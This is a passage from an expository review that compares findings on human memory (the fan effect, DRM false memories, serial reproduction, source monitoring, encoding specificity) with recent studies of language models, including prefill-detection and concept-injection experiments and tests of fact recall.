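Under the third prediction, false acceptances should also increase with the number of related items. Neither DRM study varied this number, but Cao and colleagues varied something similar in a test of the *fan effect*. The more facts people learn about a thing, the harder it becomes for them to recognize any one of those facts. A lawyer who appears in one sentence with a park and in another with a library has a fan of 2.

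GPT-4.1 read 32 sentences that each placed a person in a location, then answered questions about who was where. Its accuracy was 99.1% when every person and location appeared once and 91.5% when each appeared twice. A larger version of the test used nonsense names for objects and locations, so training data could not help. Each name was paired with 1 to 20 others. The model read 980 pairs and answered 1,960 questions, half about pairs it had read and half about new combinations of the same names. The researchers ran this five times with new names.

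They scored each answer by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to "old" (a pair it had read) and "new":

evidence = log [P(old) / P(new)]

A score of 0 means that the model assigns equal probability to the two answers. Between a fan of 1 and a fan of 20, the average score for pairs the model had read rose from 6.6 to 8.3, and the share it recognized rose from 97.0% to 98.8%. For new combinations, the average score rose from −4.7 (odds of about 110 to 1 against "old") to 0, and the share the model wrongly accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%.

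The model therefore recognized pairs that were in the text but became worse at rejecting pairs that were not. False acceptances also rose during the test, from 12.7% in the first batch of questions to 64.9% in the last, as earlier questions accumulated in the context window. Cao and colleagues did not examine the model's internals, but its attention mechanism may contribute. The proportions that an attention head assigns always sum to one, so the head still returns a blend of the nearest matches when a pair isn't in the text.

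Human results are partly similar. In a 1983 experiment that Cao and colleagues cite, false acceptances rose from 9% at a fan of 1 to 22% at a fan of 4, while recognition of true pairs showed no consistent decline. In an older experiment, recognition of true pairs fell too. The language model's pattern fits *global matching* theories better than ACT-R, a well-known computer model of human thinking. In global matching theories, an item feels more familiar the more it matches all the studied items combined, so a new pair made from often-repeated names can feel familiar. The pattern does not fit ACT-R because, in ACT-R, each additional association weakens the links to the others and so reduces the evidence for true pairs. Cao and colleagues have yet to fit both theories to their data.

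These results support the prediction that overlap produces false acceptances. But nonsense names have no typical partners, so a schema cannot have caused the errors. The errors are closer to memory conjunction errors.

### False memories from similarity alone

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) reports a much closer match with people, but from a different kind of system, an *embedding model*. Such a model converts a text into a single vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The researchers used a model called BGE-large to convert the words of 24 published DRM lists into vectors. They counted a word as "remembered" if its cosine similarity to the listed words was at least 0.82. By this rule, the model accepted the missing word 58.3% of the time, compared with about 55% for people.

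Barman and colleagues argue that brains and machines both make these errors because any system that organizes information by meaning and retrieves it by similarity will confuse related items.

The match with the human figure depends on the threshold. Barman and colleagues chose 0.82 because no unrelated word reached it, and they did not adjust it to improve the match. But any higher threshold would also exclude the unrelated words, and a high enough one would exclude the missing words too. The researchers call their choice a convention. Their more robust finding is that the missing words scored higher than unrelated words across a wide range of thresholds.

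The human figure of 55% is also a questionable comparison, because it comes from Roediger and McDermott's recall test. Accepting or rejecting a given word is more like their recognition tests, where the rate was over 70% in some conditions. The sample is small, too. A rate of 0.583 is 14 of the 24 lists, so one list changes it by about four percentage points.

BGE-large is designed for sentences and longer passages, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that a model suited to single words might give a different rate. A more serious problem is that psychologists built the lists from words that people associate with the missing word. An embedding model that has learned how English speakers use words should place "sleep" near "bed" and "tired". Doing so shows that it has learned these associations, which it would do however human memory works.

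The embedding test's acceptance rule also never checks the exact wording of the list, which a chatbot has in its context window. In the terms of fuzzy-trace theory, a word's vector holds something like its gist. A chatbot can check whether "sleep" is actually on the list. Its vectors also reflect similarity of meaning, yet most of the larger models rejected the missing words, so similarity is clearly not sufficient for this kind of false memory, though it may be necessary.

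The same paper simulates forgetting. The share of material people retain falls roughly as a power of time, t^(−b), with b around 0.5, so waiting four times as long halves what they retain. The researchers stored 1,000 facts with ages of up to 30 simulated days. With 10,000 competing sentences in the store, b was 0.46. Without competitors it was 0.009, so waiting four times as long reduces retention by only about 1%. Competition therefore mattered far more than time, though the researchers had built a human-like decay into the similarity scores and searched for settings that gave realistic results. This could affect chatbots indirectly, because if search software picks the wrong passage from a crowded store, the model never receives the right one.

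### Retelling a text that is still there

In Bartlett's experiments, texts moved towards the familiar as people retold them in a chain, and texts also drift when language models do the retelling. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023. According to *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), the models' retellings in that experiment showed human-like biases, including a preference for negative information and for details that fit gender stereotypes.

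Perez and colleagues then built chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts, from scientific abstracts to stories. Depending on the chain, each model had to rephrase the text it received without changing the meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were, and related each measure at the end of a chain to its value at the start:

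final value = I + s × initial value

Here s is the share of the original differences between texts that remains after the chain. If s is less than 1, repeated chains converge on I / (1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call an *attractor*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that I is 8 and s is 0.2. The attractor is then 8 / 0.8 = 10, and a text that starts at 20 ends the chain at 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 12, a fifth of its original distance from the attractor. If that change is spread evenly over 50 retellings, each one preserves about 97% of the distance, so any single retelling could look faithful.

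Attractors were strongest when models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. The attractors also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

This looks like the drift in human chains, but the models change the text because their task is to write a new one. Bartlett's participants wrote the story down from memory, whereas each model in a chain has the complete previous version in its context window. Models can copy such material very well. When de Langis and colleagues asked their six models to repeat lists of up to 50 random digits, the models did so almost perfectly, while people manage about seven.

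Instructions affect how much models change a message when they pass it on. In a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, 15 simulated people passed on a message after being told to be as accurate as possible. *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated the experiment with and without this instruction. Without it, the messages became less similar to the original significantly faster, so the instruction had produced some of the accuracy that the earlier study reported. In a third condition, the simulated people were told to be as inaccurate as possible. The decline in similarity did not differ significantly from the decline without instructions, but the result was borderline (p = 0.08), so the two may still differ.

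Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tracked 26 details from an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries through 100 chains of 100 steps each, using Gemini 3.0 Flash. On average, 8.8 details survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived. Quotations and cautious wording, such as a budget being "likely to increase", usually disappeared within a few steps.

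The final versions had only about 50 words. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the models mostly deleted details rather than replacing them with generic ones. Bartlett's participants also left details out, but they replaced some with generic ones, such as turning canoes into boats. The instruction to share "the important parts" probably explains much of the models' deletion, because a model that follows it will shorten the story even if it could repeat every word.

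Other texts in the same study did move towards something typical. The researchers wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, from very cautious to absolutely certain, and rated how certain each one sounded from 0 to 10. The ratings initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten versions had average ratings close to 4.4, and the range had shrunk to an eighth of its original size. The cautious versions had become more confident and the confident ones more cautious. People's memories of the sizes of apples shift towards the middle in the same way.

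A balanced article about data privacy, which attributed three points of view to the people who held them, changed in a similar way. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three survived on average, and many versions had turned the disagreement into a framework with numbered points. The models had made the article more like a chatbot's explanation. This resembles the effect of a schema, but the schema shaped how the models wrote the new text, not how they remembered the old one.

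*Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) studied BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words. The researchers repeatedly hid one randomly chosen token in a sentence and let BERT replace it while all the other tokens stayed visible. After many rounds, the sentences reflected BERT's expectations rather than the starting sentence, without any forgetting in the human sense. Word frequency rankings in these sentences and in BERT's training text had a correlation of 0.75.

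Except in rare restarts from a fully hidden sentence, the researchers removed only one token at a time. Drift towards typical wording therefore shows what a model expects, as it does with people, but it is not evidence that the model has forgotten anything. A better test of memory would ask the model for an exact copy and check whether it replaces any original words with more typical ones.

### Familiar things with one detail changed

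Models make more striking errors when the text or image they are given closely resembles something they learned in training. In one example from *Knowledge overshadowing*, GPT-4o gave the cat in Schrödinger's thought experiment a 50% chance of being alive, even though the prompt said it was dead. Researchers have since built tests for this kind of error.

For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), researchers added a leg to pictures of 91 well-known animals to test whether models would count the legs or report the usual number. Most recent models still miscount the legs in at least one of these pictures, which shows a five-legged wolf. *BaseRSI* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Terra answered five in all three attempts, while the other closed models answered four in all 18 of theirs.

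The answer "four" is typical of wolves, as the first prediction requires, but the models may not have seen the fifth leg clearly. *BaseRSI* also tested a less capable model, which described "a normal walking dog" when the wolf was represented with 84 image tokens, 36 of them covering the legs. Given a finer view with 2,124 tokens, it listed each leg and answered "five" in all five attempts. Better evidence made the same expectation matter much less, as Bayes' rule would predict. This model, at least, had misperceived the image, like the people who named books while looking at a photograph of an office without any.

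Riddles provide a cleaner test, because every word is legible. In one classic riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed the last word to "Monday", so the answer is that three days have passed. They made 30 such pairs and tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without extended reasoning. The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly, but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the answer assumed a trick that was no longer there.

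A model could make this error because it recalls the original riddle's solution, or because it has learned that questions worded like riddles usually have a trick. Fascendini and colleagues tested for recall by giving each model the first 40% of the original riddles and asking it to continue them word for word. If a model could do this for a riddle, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. Memory of the original riddle therefore seems to contribute to the error, though the expectation of a trick may also contribute.

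The problem also occurs with longer logic puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 well-known puzzles and added 149 variants with different answers. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, often repeating the standard solution. Prompts that asked for more structured thinking helped but did not remove the gap.

Reconstruction usually fills in details that are missing or poorly remembered. In these errors, the detail that should determine the answer is in the prompt, yet the model still gives the standard version it learned in training, so a weak trace cannot be the reason. In the additive account of recall, the changed word may add too little to the logits to outweigh a very well-learned answer, but neither riddle study examined the models' internals to test this.

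The 100 adults whom Fascendini and colleagues tested correctly answered 50.5% of the original riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones, the opposite of the models' pattern. This does not show that people avoid the models' mistake, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle. The remaining participants had no stored solution to repeat. A fairer comparison would use people who know the riddles by heart.

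## Can a model tell where its information came from?

The fourth prediction is that a system that recalls by reconstruction should sometimes attribute correct information to the wrong source, or mistake something it produced for something it was told.

A language model should confuse sources mostly when recalling what it learned in training, and much less when using information from the current conversation. In a chat, special markers in the context window separate the user's messages from the model's own, so the source of each sentence is available to the model, whereas the weights contain no such markers.

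### What training leaves out

Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and the source of a claim rarely helps with that. If a document contains the sentence "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams", training makes "Microsoft" more probable after "Lora Johnston works at". The document's name doesn't affect this unless it appears in the text. If other documents repeat the claim, training on them adjusts the same weights.

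The result resembles semantic memory. Many people who know that Descartes died in Sweden could not say where they learned it. A person can admit this, but models often name a source anyway. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models invented up to 91% of their references. Even when the reference was real, 24 to 46% of the attributions were wrong.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried labeling training documents so that a model could cite them as sources. They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, and each fact appeared in only one document. A document's label joined the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a small model, TinyLlama, on all the documents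 and used half of them to teach it to answer questions and cite a label. Then they tested it on the other half.

The model cited poorly when the label appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document. When the label appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those answers. The surnames in the labels helped somewhat, but the model still chose the right document 39.8% of the time when the labels were random numbers.

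Khalifa and colleagues think that a single label at the end of a document teaches the model to predict the label from the whole document, whereas a question about Lora Johnston's employer involves only one fact from it. Consistent with this, such a label worked much better when the model answered the question and then wrote out the rest of the document before giving the label, which recreated the text that had come before the label in training.

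Learning a fact and learning its source also required different kinds of repetition. Copying facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations. Citations improved only when the researchers trained the model on several versions of the same document, with the sentences reordered and the label unchanged. The model also had more trouble citing documents that contained more facts. This resembles the fan effect, in which each additional association makes the others harder to recognize.

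Huang, Chen and colleagues applied the method to Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, with titles as labels. When they only added the title at the end of each text, the model could cite passages it had memorized word for word, but it rarely learned to cite the source of a paraphrased fact. In fuzzy-trace theory's terms, the label was attached to the verbatim trace and not to the gist. They then trained the models on generated questions that went from a title to its facts and from facts to their title. In two Qwen2.5 models, this raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points. GPT-4.1, without this training, answered many more questions correctly than the Qwen models but cited less reliably.

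Both teams made the task easier by allowing the models to produce only labels that existed, so the models could not invent a source. Their results still support one part of the prediction, that asking for a source helps if training has linked the source to the fact. Ordinary training does little to create that link.

### Words supplied and words made up

Psychologists test reality monitoring by having people read some words and think of others, then asking which were which. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted this test for six models (four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two Llama models), using word pairs drawn from 36 DRM lists. For half the pairs, the model received both words and had to repeat the second. For the other half, it received only the first word and had to generate the second. It then judged whether the second word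 was "external" (given to it) or "internal" (self-generated).

When the question came straight after each pair, all six models identified every self-generated word, which is unsurprising because the prompt with its blank was still directly above the question. Results for supplied words ranged from about chance to 100%. Errors occurred mainly because models had written a different word instead of copying the supplied one, which the smaller Gemma model did 63% of the time in one format. After this substitution, a model can't reasonably be expected to identify the source of "the word".

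In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the researchers asked about any of them. Each question gave only the first word of a pair. In half of the runs, the models received feedback on each answer.

| | Supplied words judged correctly | Self-generated words judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76% | 38% |
| With feedback | 57% | 57% |
| Average | 66% | 48% |

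Ranjan and colleagues read this as support for the source monitoring framework, in which perceived items are easier to identify because they have richer detail. They also report that people make a similar error on such word pairs, mistaking imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse.

But a preference for one answer would produce the same pattern. A model that answered "external" 76% of the time, regardless of the pair, would correctly label 76% of supplied words and 24% of self-generated ones. Without feedback, the six models called 76% of supplied words and 62% of self-generated words external. Only the difference of about 15 percentage points reflects any ability to tell them apart. One version of Gemma called every self-generated word external in 376 of 400 runs.

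Psychologists separate ability from preference with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(self-generated words called internal) − z(supplied words called internal)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. A model that calls both kinds of word internal equally often has a d′ of 0, whichever answer it prefers. A model with a d′ of 2 and no preference would be right 84% of the time. Without feedback, most of the models had a d′ of about 0. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d′ of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. The averages in the table therefore combine Llama's results with those of several models that mostly could not do the task.

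Feedback raised Llama 3.3's d′ to 2.3 after 10 pairs, but the smaller Gemma model's d′ fell to −0.95, which means that Gemma tended to give the wrong answer.

The bias may also have a different cause in models than in people. When a related word comes to mind easily, people remember little mental effort, which is one of the signs they use to tell that they produced a word themselves. So the more closely related the words are, the more often people should mistake their own word for one they read. In the models, relatedness had almost no effect on these judgments. In the first experiment, the models copied related words correctly slightly more often. In the second, they were slightly more confident in their judgments about related pairs, whether or not they were right.

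The delay also differed from a human delay in that it consisted of more text, and the earlier pairs remained in the conversation. Llama 3.3's results suggest that the answers could still be found there, so the other models probably failed to retrieve them. However, the researchers left the context window at their software's default length, and any pairs beyond that limit would have been missing. The prediction that models would rarely confuse sources within a conversation was too optimistic for most of these models.

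### Did the model mean to say that?

Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply, or a whole earlier reply, and let the model continue as if the words were its own. This is called *prefilling*. It gives researchers another way to test reality monitoring, because the markers in the context window wrongly label the inserted text as the model's. To detect that text, the model has to use other evidence.

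One possible cue is surprise. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next token, using a quantity called entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each candidate token, and Σ means adding the results for all candidates. If the model is certain of one token, H is 0. If two tokens each have a 50% chance, H is 0.69. The researchers had five chat models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. Llama 3.1 70B did not show it before it was trained as an assistant.

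In the source monitoring framework, people use the qualities of a memory as evidence of where it came from. A model could similarly use low surprise as evidence that it wrote a text, since its own text contains few tokens that it found improbable. G. and Lindsey found that surprising tokens make the model less certain about what comes next, and that changing the internal signal that tracks surprise also changes the model's certainty.

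Llama 3.1 70B relied on different evidence, however, when G. and Lindsey asked it directly whether the start of its answer had been inserted. They asked it to "think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and began its reply with "Haggis is". The model correctly reported that the opening was not its own. Then, after the model had finished its answer and just before it gave its verdict, the researchers replaced the vectors stored at the words of the question with those from a prompt that asked about haggis. In four of the five topics they tested this way, the probability that the model reported an insertion fell below 1%. It had apparently formed a plan while reading the question and compared the answer with that plan. The part of the change related to surprise had no effect on the verdict.

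Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2025, describes a related experiment on Claude models. The model read a sentence, and the researchers asked which word came to mind. They inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident.

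Lindsey next added a vector representing the concept of bread to the model's residual stream while it was reading the sentence, before it reached the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted "bread" as its own word and made up an explanation for it. Sometimes the explanation was so odd that the model withdrew it, but it stated more plausible ones with confidence.

Two controls strengthen the result. Planting a different concept did not have the same effect, so the disturbance alone was not responsible. Planting the right concept after the inserted word did not work either, so the model's answer did not simply depend on which concept was active when it answered. The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect appeared only in a narrow range of layers, slightly past the middle of the network.

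This is the closest parallel to human source monitoring so far. People who hear a DRM list may think of "sleep" and later mistake the thought for a word they heard. Claude made the opposite mistake and took a word from outside for its own thought. In both cases the judgment seems to rest on evidence about what was in mind at the time, and false evidence produces a false judgment. Still, the model may have worked out again what it would have said, given a sentence that now had bread mixed into it, rather than consulted a record of its earlier intention. Lindsey describes these as two ends of a range and does not settle which is closer to the truth.

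Models can also detect that something is wrong without knowing what it is. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) planted concepts in large open models. The models often noticed that something had been planted but named the wrong concept, usually a common, concrete one such as "apple". This fits the first prediction, that models give a typical answer when they lack the particular information.

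Detection is patchy when no concepts have been planted. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's usual preferences, for example in favour of blockbuster games when it normally chose indie games. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own text. Its average accuracy across inserted text and its own text was 55 to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. More thorough questioning raised detection of inserted reasoning to 95%, so the model often had evidence that the simpler question failed to bring out.

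Some of that evidence has little to do with memory, because a model can use it to judge who wrote a message without remembering writing anything. In another part of the study, software had left hidden formatting tags in messages taken from GPT-5.2. Claude mentioned the tags as a reason for its judgment, and removing them substantially changed how often it said it hadn't written the messages.

### Has the model seen this document before?

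Many products search for documents and put them in the model's context window before it answers. If a document was also in the model's training data, the answer could come from training or from the context window, and its wording may not show which. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for signs of the source, using a method they call *Computational Reality Monitoring*.

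They run the model on the same task with and without the document and compare the vectors at the last token:

shift = (vector with the document − vector without it) · v

The vector v is the direction in which these differences vary most, and the dot product keeps only the part of the difference along v. This gives one number for each selected layer. A simple classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

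The researchers measured the method's success by the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen document from the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Methods that used only the probability the model assigned to the document's text reached 0.55 to 0.60.

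That comparison favors the new method, because it has access to the model's internal vectors and the older ones do not. When Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on the vectors for the document alone, without comparing the two runs, it scored 0.72 to 0.83 and outperformed their method on both Llama models.

The method also does less than its name implies. The classifier predicts whether the model was trained on a document, not where a particular answer came from. A model trained on a page about the Colosseum can still copy "Italy" from the page in its prompt. Yu and colleagues say clearly that their method does not identify the source of any single answer. It detects something like human familiarity, and a person can find a book familiar while reading a sentence from it for the first time.

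Even the claim about familiarity depends on how the researchers chose the documents. The "seen" passages came from Wikipedia versions dated before 20 March 2017, and the "unseen" ones from after 1 February 2018. Because the two groups differ in date as well as supposed exposure, a classifier could tell them apart by picking up newer people, events or vocabulary. More basically, all nine models came out years after 2018, so their training data may well include the later passages. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the dates indicate likely exposure but do not verify it.

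They did test whether differences in topic could explain the result. When they paired each seen passage with an unseen one on a similar topic, the AUC of three models changed by no more than 0.06. Topic is therefore an unlikely explanation, but passages on the same topic can still come from different years, so differences in date could still affect the result. The method also worked on a collection of book excerpts, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97.

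On a third benchmark, MIMIR, the method's score fell to between 0.49 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues say this is because the seen and unseen texts in MIMIR come from different collections, which hides the effect of exposure. This explanation is puzzling, because texts from different collections should normally be easier to tell apart. It is at least as likely that the method depends on a cue, such as date, that is present in the Wikipedia passages and missing from MIMIR. The models may also have seen both groups of MIMIR texts, or neither. To decide between these explanations, researchers could train a model from scratch on a random half of a set of documents, so that the halves differ only in exposure.

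To test where an individual answer came from, researchers can give the model a document with a detail that contradicts what it learned in training. The answer then shows whether the model relied on the document or on its training. Loftus used this approach with people, giving them misleading details after they had watched a film.

### False claims in prompts and in training

Psychologists disagreed about whether a misleading question changes a person's original memory or merely competes with it. We know that a false claim in a prompt cannot change a language model's weights, so once the claim is gone from the context window, the model is as it was before.

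A model can repeat a false claim from a prompt without confusing its sources. Developers want models to rely on the documents they are given because these may be more recent than the training data. The error resembles human source confusion only if the model would have rejected the claim had it correctly identified the source.

The prefilling experiments roughly test whether source confusion explains why models follow inserted text, though they concern preferences rather than facts. When Wang and colleagues inserted reasoning that favoured the wrong option, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted in 49% of cases, either by returning to its usual preference or by hedging, and went along with the insertion in the rest. When they inserted the beginning of an answer instead, Claude followed it in 28% of cases but said, when asked afterwards, that the text was not its own. In another 12%, it moved away from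 the inserted position but failed to identify the text as foreign. If source confusion were the whole explanation, a model that could identify the insertion should have stopped following it.

Plausibility should also matter. Broken glass is a believable detail in a film of a car crash, but a suggestion that the cars had sails probably wouldn't have persuaded anyone. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much plausibility matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a document is 20 times as likely to make a claim if the claim is true as if it is false. Reading the document would then raise the probability a reader assigns to the claim from 30% to about 90%, or from 0.1% to only about 2%.

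The altered riddles and the dead cat in Schrödinger's box show the second case going wrong. The prompt was correct, but what the model had learned in training was strong enough to override it. The same strength would keep a model from accepting a prompt's false claim that the Colosseum was in Norway. A model would be much more likely to accept a false claim about an obscure building, because it learned little about that building in training.

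False claims in training documents are more like a true change of memory, since they alter the weights. An experiment by Khalifa and colleagues shows how easily this happens, although they designed it for another purpose. The model learned where the invented people in their documents worked and studied, and its answers matched the documents on more than 80% of questions about them. These claims were easy to learn because they contradicted nothing and were plausible, such as the claim that a person called Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams.

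When a document began with a label, the model learned much of the content but could not reliably produce the label when asked about a single fact. A warning at the start that the document's contents were false could be lost in the same way, because the model would have to connect it with every claim that followed. If the warning were lost, the model would retain the false claim with no sign that it was false.

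Models trained with the label at the beginning also answered fewer questions correctly, and Khalifa and colleagues suspect that recall of the facts had come to depend on the label appearing first. A model trained with warnings might likewise seldom produce the false claims without a warning. Putting a warning after every sentence should work better than a single one at the beginning or end, as repeating the label did. But unlike an arbitrary code, "this is false" has a meaning the model has already learned, which could make the warning easier to learn or change what the model does with the claim.

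## When a model gets a fact wrong, is the fact missing or out of reach?

GPT-4o got the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation wrong, but we can't tell from the error alone whether its weights lacked the title or the question didn't prompt the model to retrieve it. Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone drew this distinction for human memory in 1966. A memory is *available* if a person still has it, and *accessible* if the person can retrieve it with the cues at hand. In their experiment, students learned lists of words grouped into categories. Students who saw the category names during the test recalled more words than those given only a blank sheet, so the second group must still have had many of the words they didn't write down in memory.

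The fifth prediction, that cues resembling the learning situation help recall, comes from Tulving and Thomson's principle of encoding specificity. In their experiments, people who had studied pairs such as "train" and "black" sometimes failed to recognize "black" as a word they had studied, yet recalled it when they saw "train". Recognition is normally easier than recall, but here the recall test gave people the better cue.

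### Two tests of the same fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) applied the distinction to language models with WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of these facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

To test encoding, the researchers gave a model the start of the Wikipedia article, up to the word "bassist", and let it continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist's name. The model attempted each task eight times, and the fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task were correct.

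To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the bassist, and two *reverse* questions named the bassist and asked for the band. In each pair, one question stayed close to Wikipedia's wording and the other used everyday language. A model had to pass all four. They also repeated these questions with *thinking*, in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers, but did not allow thinking in the encoding tests.

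The February 2026 study covers 13 models: the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and four sizes of Gemma 3. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. The table shows results for five of the 13, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
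|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall about a third. With thinking, Gemini recalled 58% of these facts and GPT-5 recalled 64%. Across all the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of such facts, compared with under 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test.

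Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle for the best models. They also say that a larger model stores more facts without necessarily gaining better access to them, but their figures suggest that access improves too. With thinking allowed, Gemma 3 1B recalled about 10% of the facts it had encoded, and Gemma 3 27B recalled about 59%.

The gap between encoding and recall also depends on how strict the two tests are. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks independently. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99% of the time but all four recall questions only 66% of the time, even though no task was harder than another. Real results are not independent, but the stricter rule for recall must account for some of the gap. On the two direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 65% on all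 four.

### Does the passage remind the model or give the answer away?

A typical passage in the encoding test has about 100 words. It could cue a stored fact, or it could give the model enough evidence to work out an answer it never stored. A model that knows a lot about Glasgow bands of the 1980s might guess the bassist from the other names in the passage. Psychologists had the same problem with the typewriter in Brewer and Treyens's office, because people who reported it could have remembered it or inferred it from what offices usually contain.

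Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a language model select facts that would be hard to guess from the passage, and by not letting the tested models think before answering. Neither precaution fully prevents guessing, since a model can guess without writing out its reasoning. Gemma 3 1B's low score shows that the passages do not simply contain the answers, but a larger model has more knowledge to guess with.

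We can estimate how much guessing would matter. If a model has stored a share *e* of the facts and guesses a share *g* of the rest correctly, then

pass rate = e + (1 − e) × g

e = (pass rate − g) / (1 − g)

Gemini 3 Pro passed the test for 98% of the facts. Even if it could correctly guess half of the facts it had not stored, *e* would be (0.98 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 96%. The same assumption would reduce Gemma 3 27B's figure from 76% to 53%. Guessing could greatly inflate the results of weaker models, but it would have to succeed almost every time to overturn the result for the strongest. Researchers could measure *g* by using passages about events that happened after a model's training ended.

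The results support only part of the fifth prediction. Putting the original passage before a question helped, as encoding specificity implies. But Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that kept Wikipedia's wording and everyday ones in any of 104 statistical comparisons. The surrounding context seems to matter much more than the phrasing.

### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking reduced this 21-point gap to 12.5 points.

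The strongest models seem to have stored a trace of many rare facts they get wrong, but a bare question is too weak a cue to retrieve it. Such errors are often taken as a sign that the model never learned the fact, and this could still be true of, for example, the title of a dissertation that appears on only a few web pages. Even the least-viewed pages tested are on Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training text.

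### Facts that work in only one direction

Reverse questions were also harder for GPT-5, which passed the direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. This is a milder form of the *reversal curse*, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", using 30 wordings of each. GPT-3 supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. In a matching experiment, the training statements put the name first. When the model was then given only the description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

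The pattern was similar for real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues asked it to name the children of the parents it had identified correctly, it succeeded only 33% of the time. It named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son. The researchers suspect that training texts seldom mention the parent first.

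A cue that retrieves a fact only in the order it was learned is an extreme case of encoding specificity. This limit follows from next-token prediction, which trains models to go from earlier words to later ones. People who learn who composed a symphony can usually also say what that composer wrote. Models can do the same when the statement is in their context window, so the difficulty lies in their parametric memory.

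### Recognizing an answer and producing it

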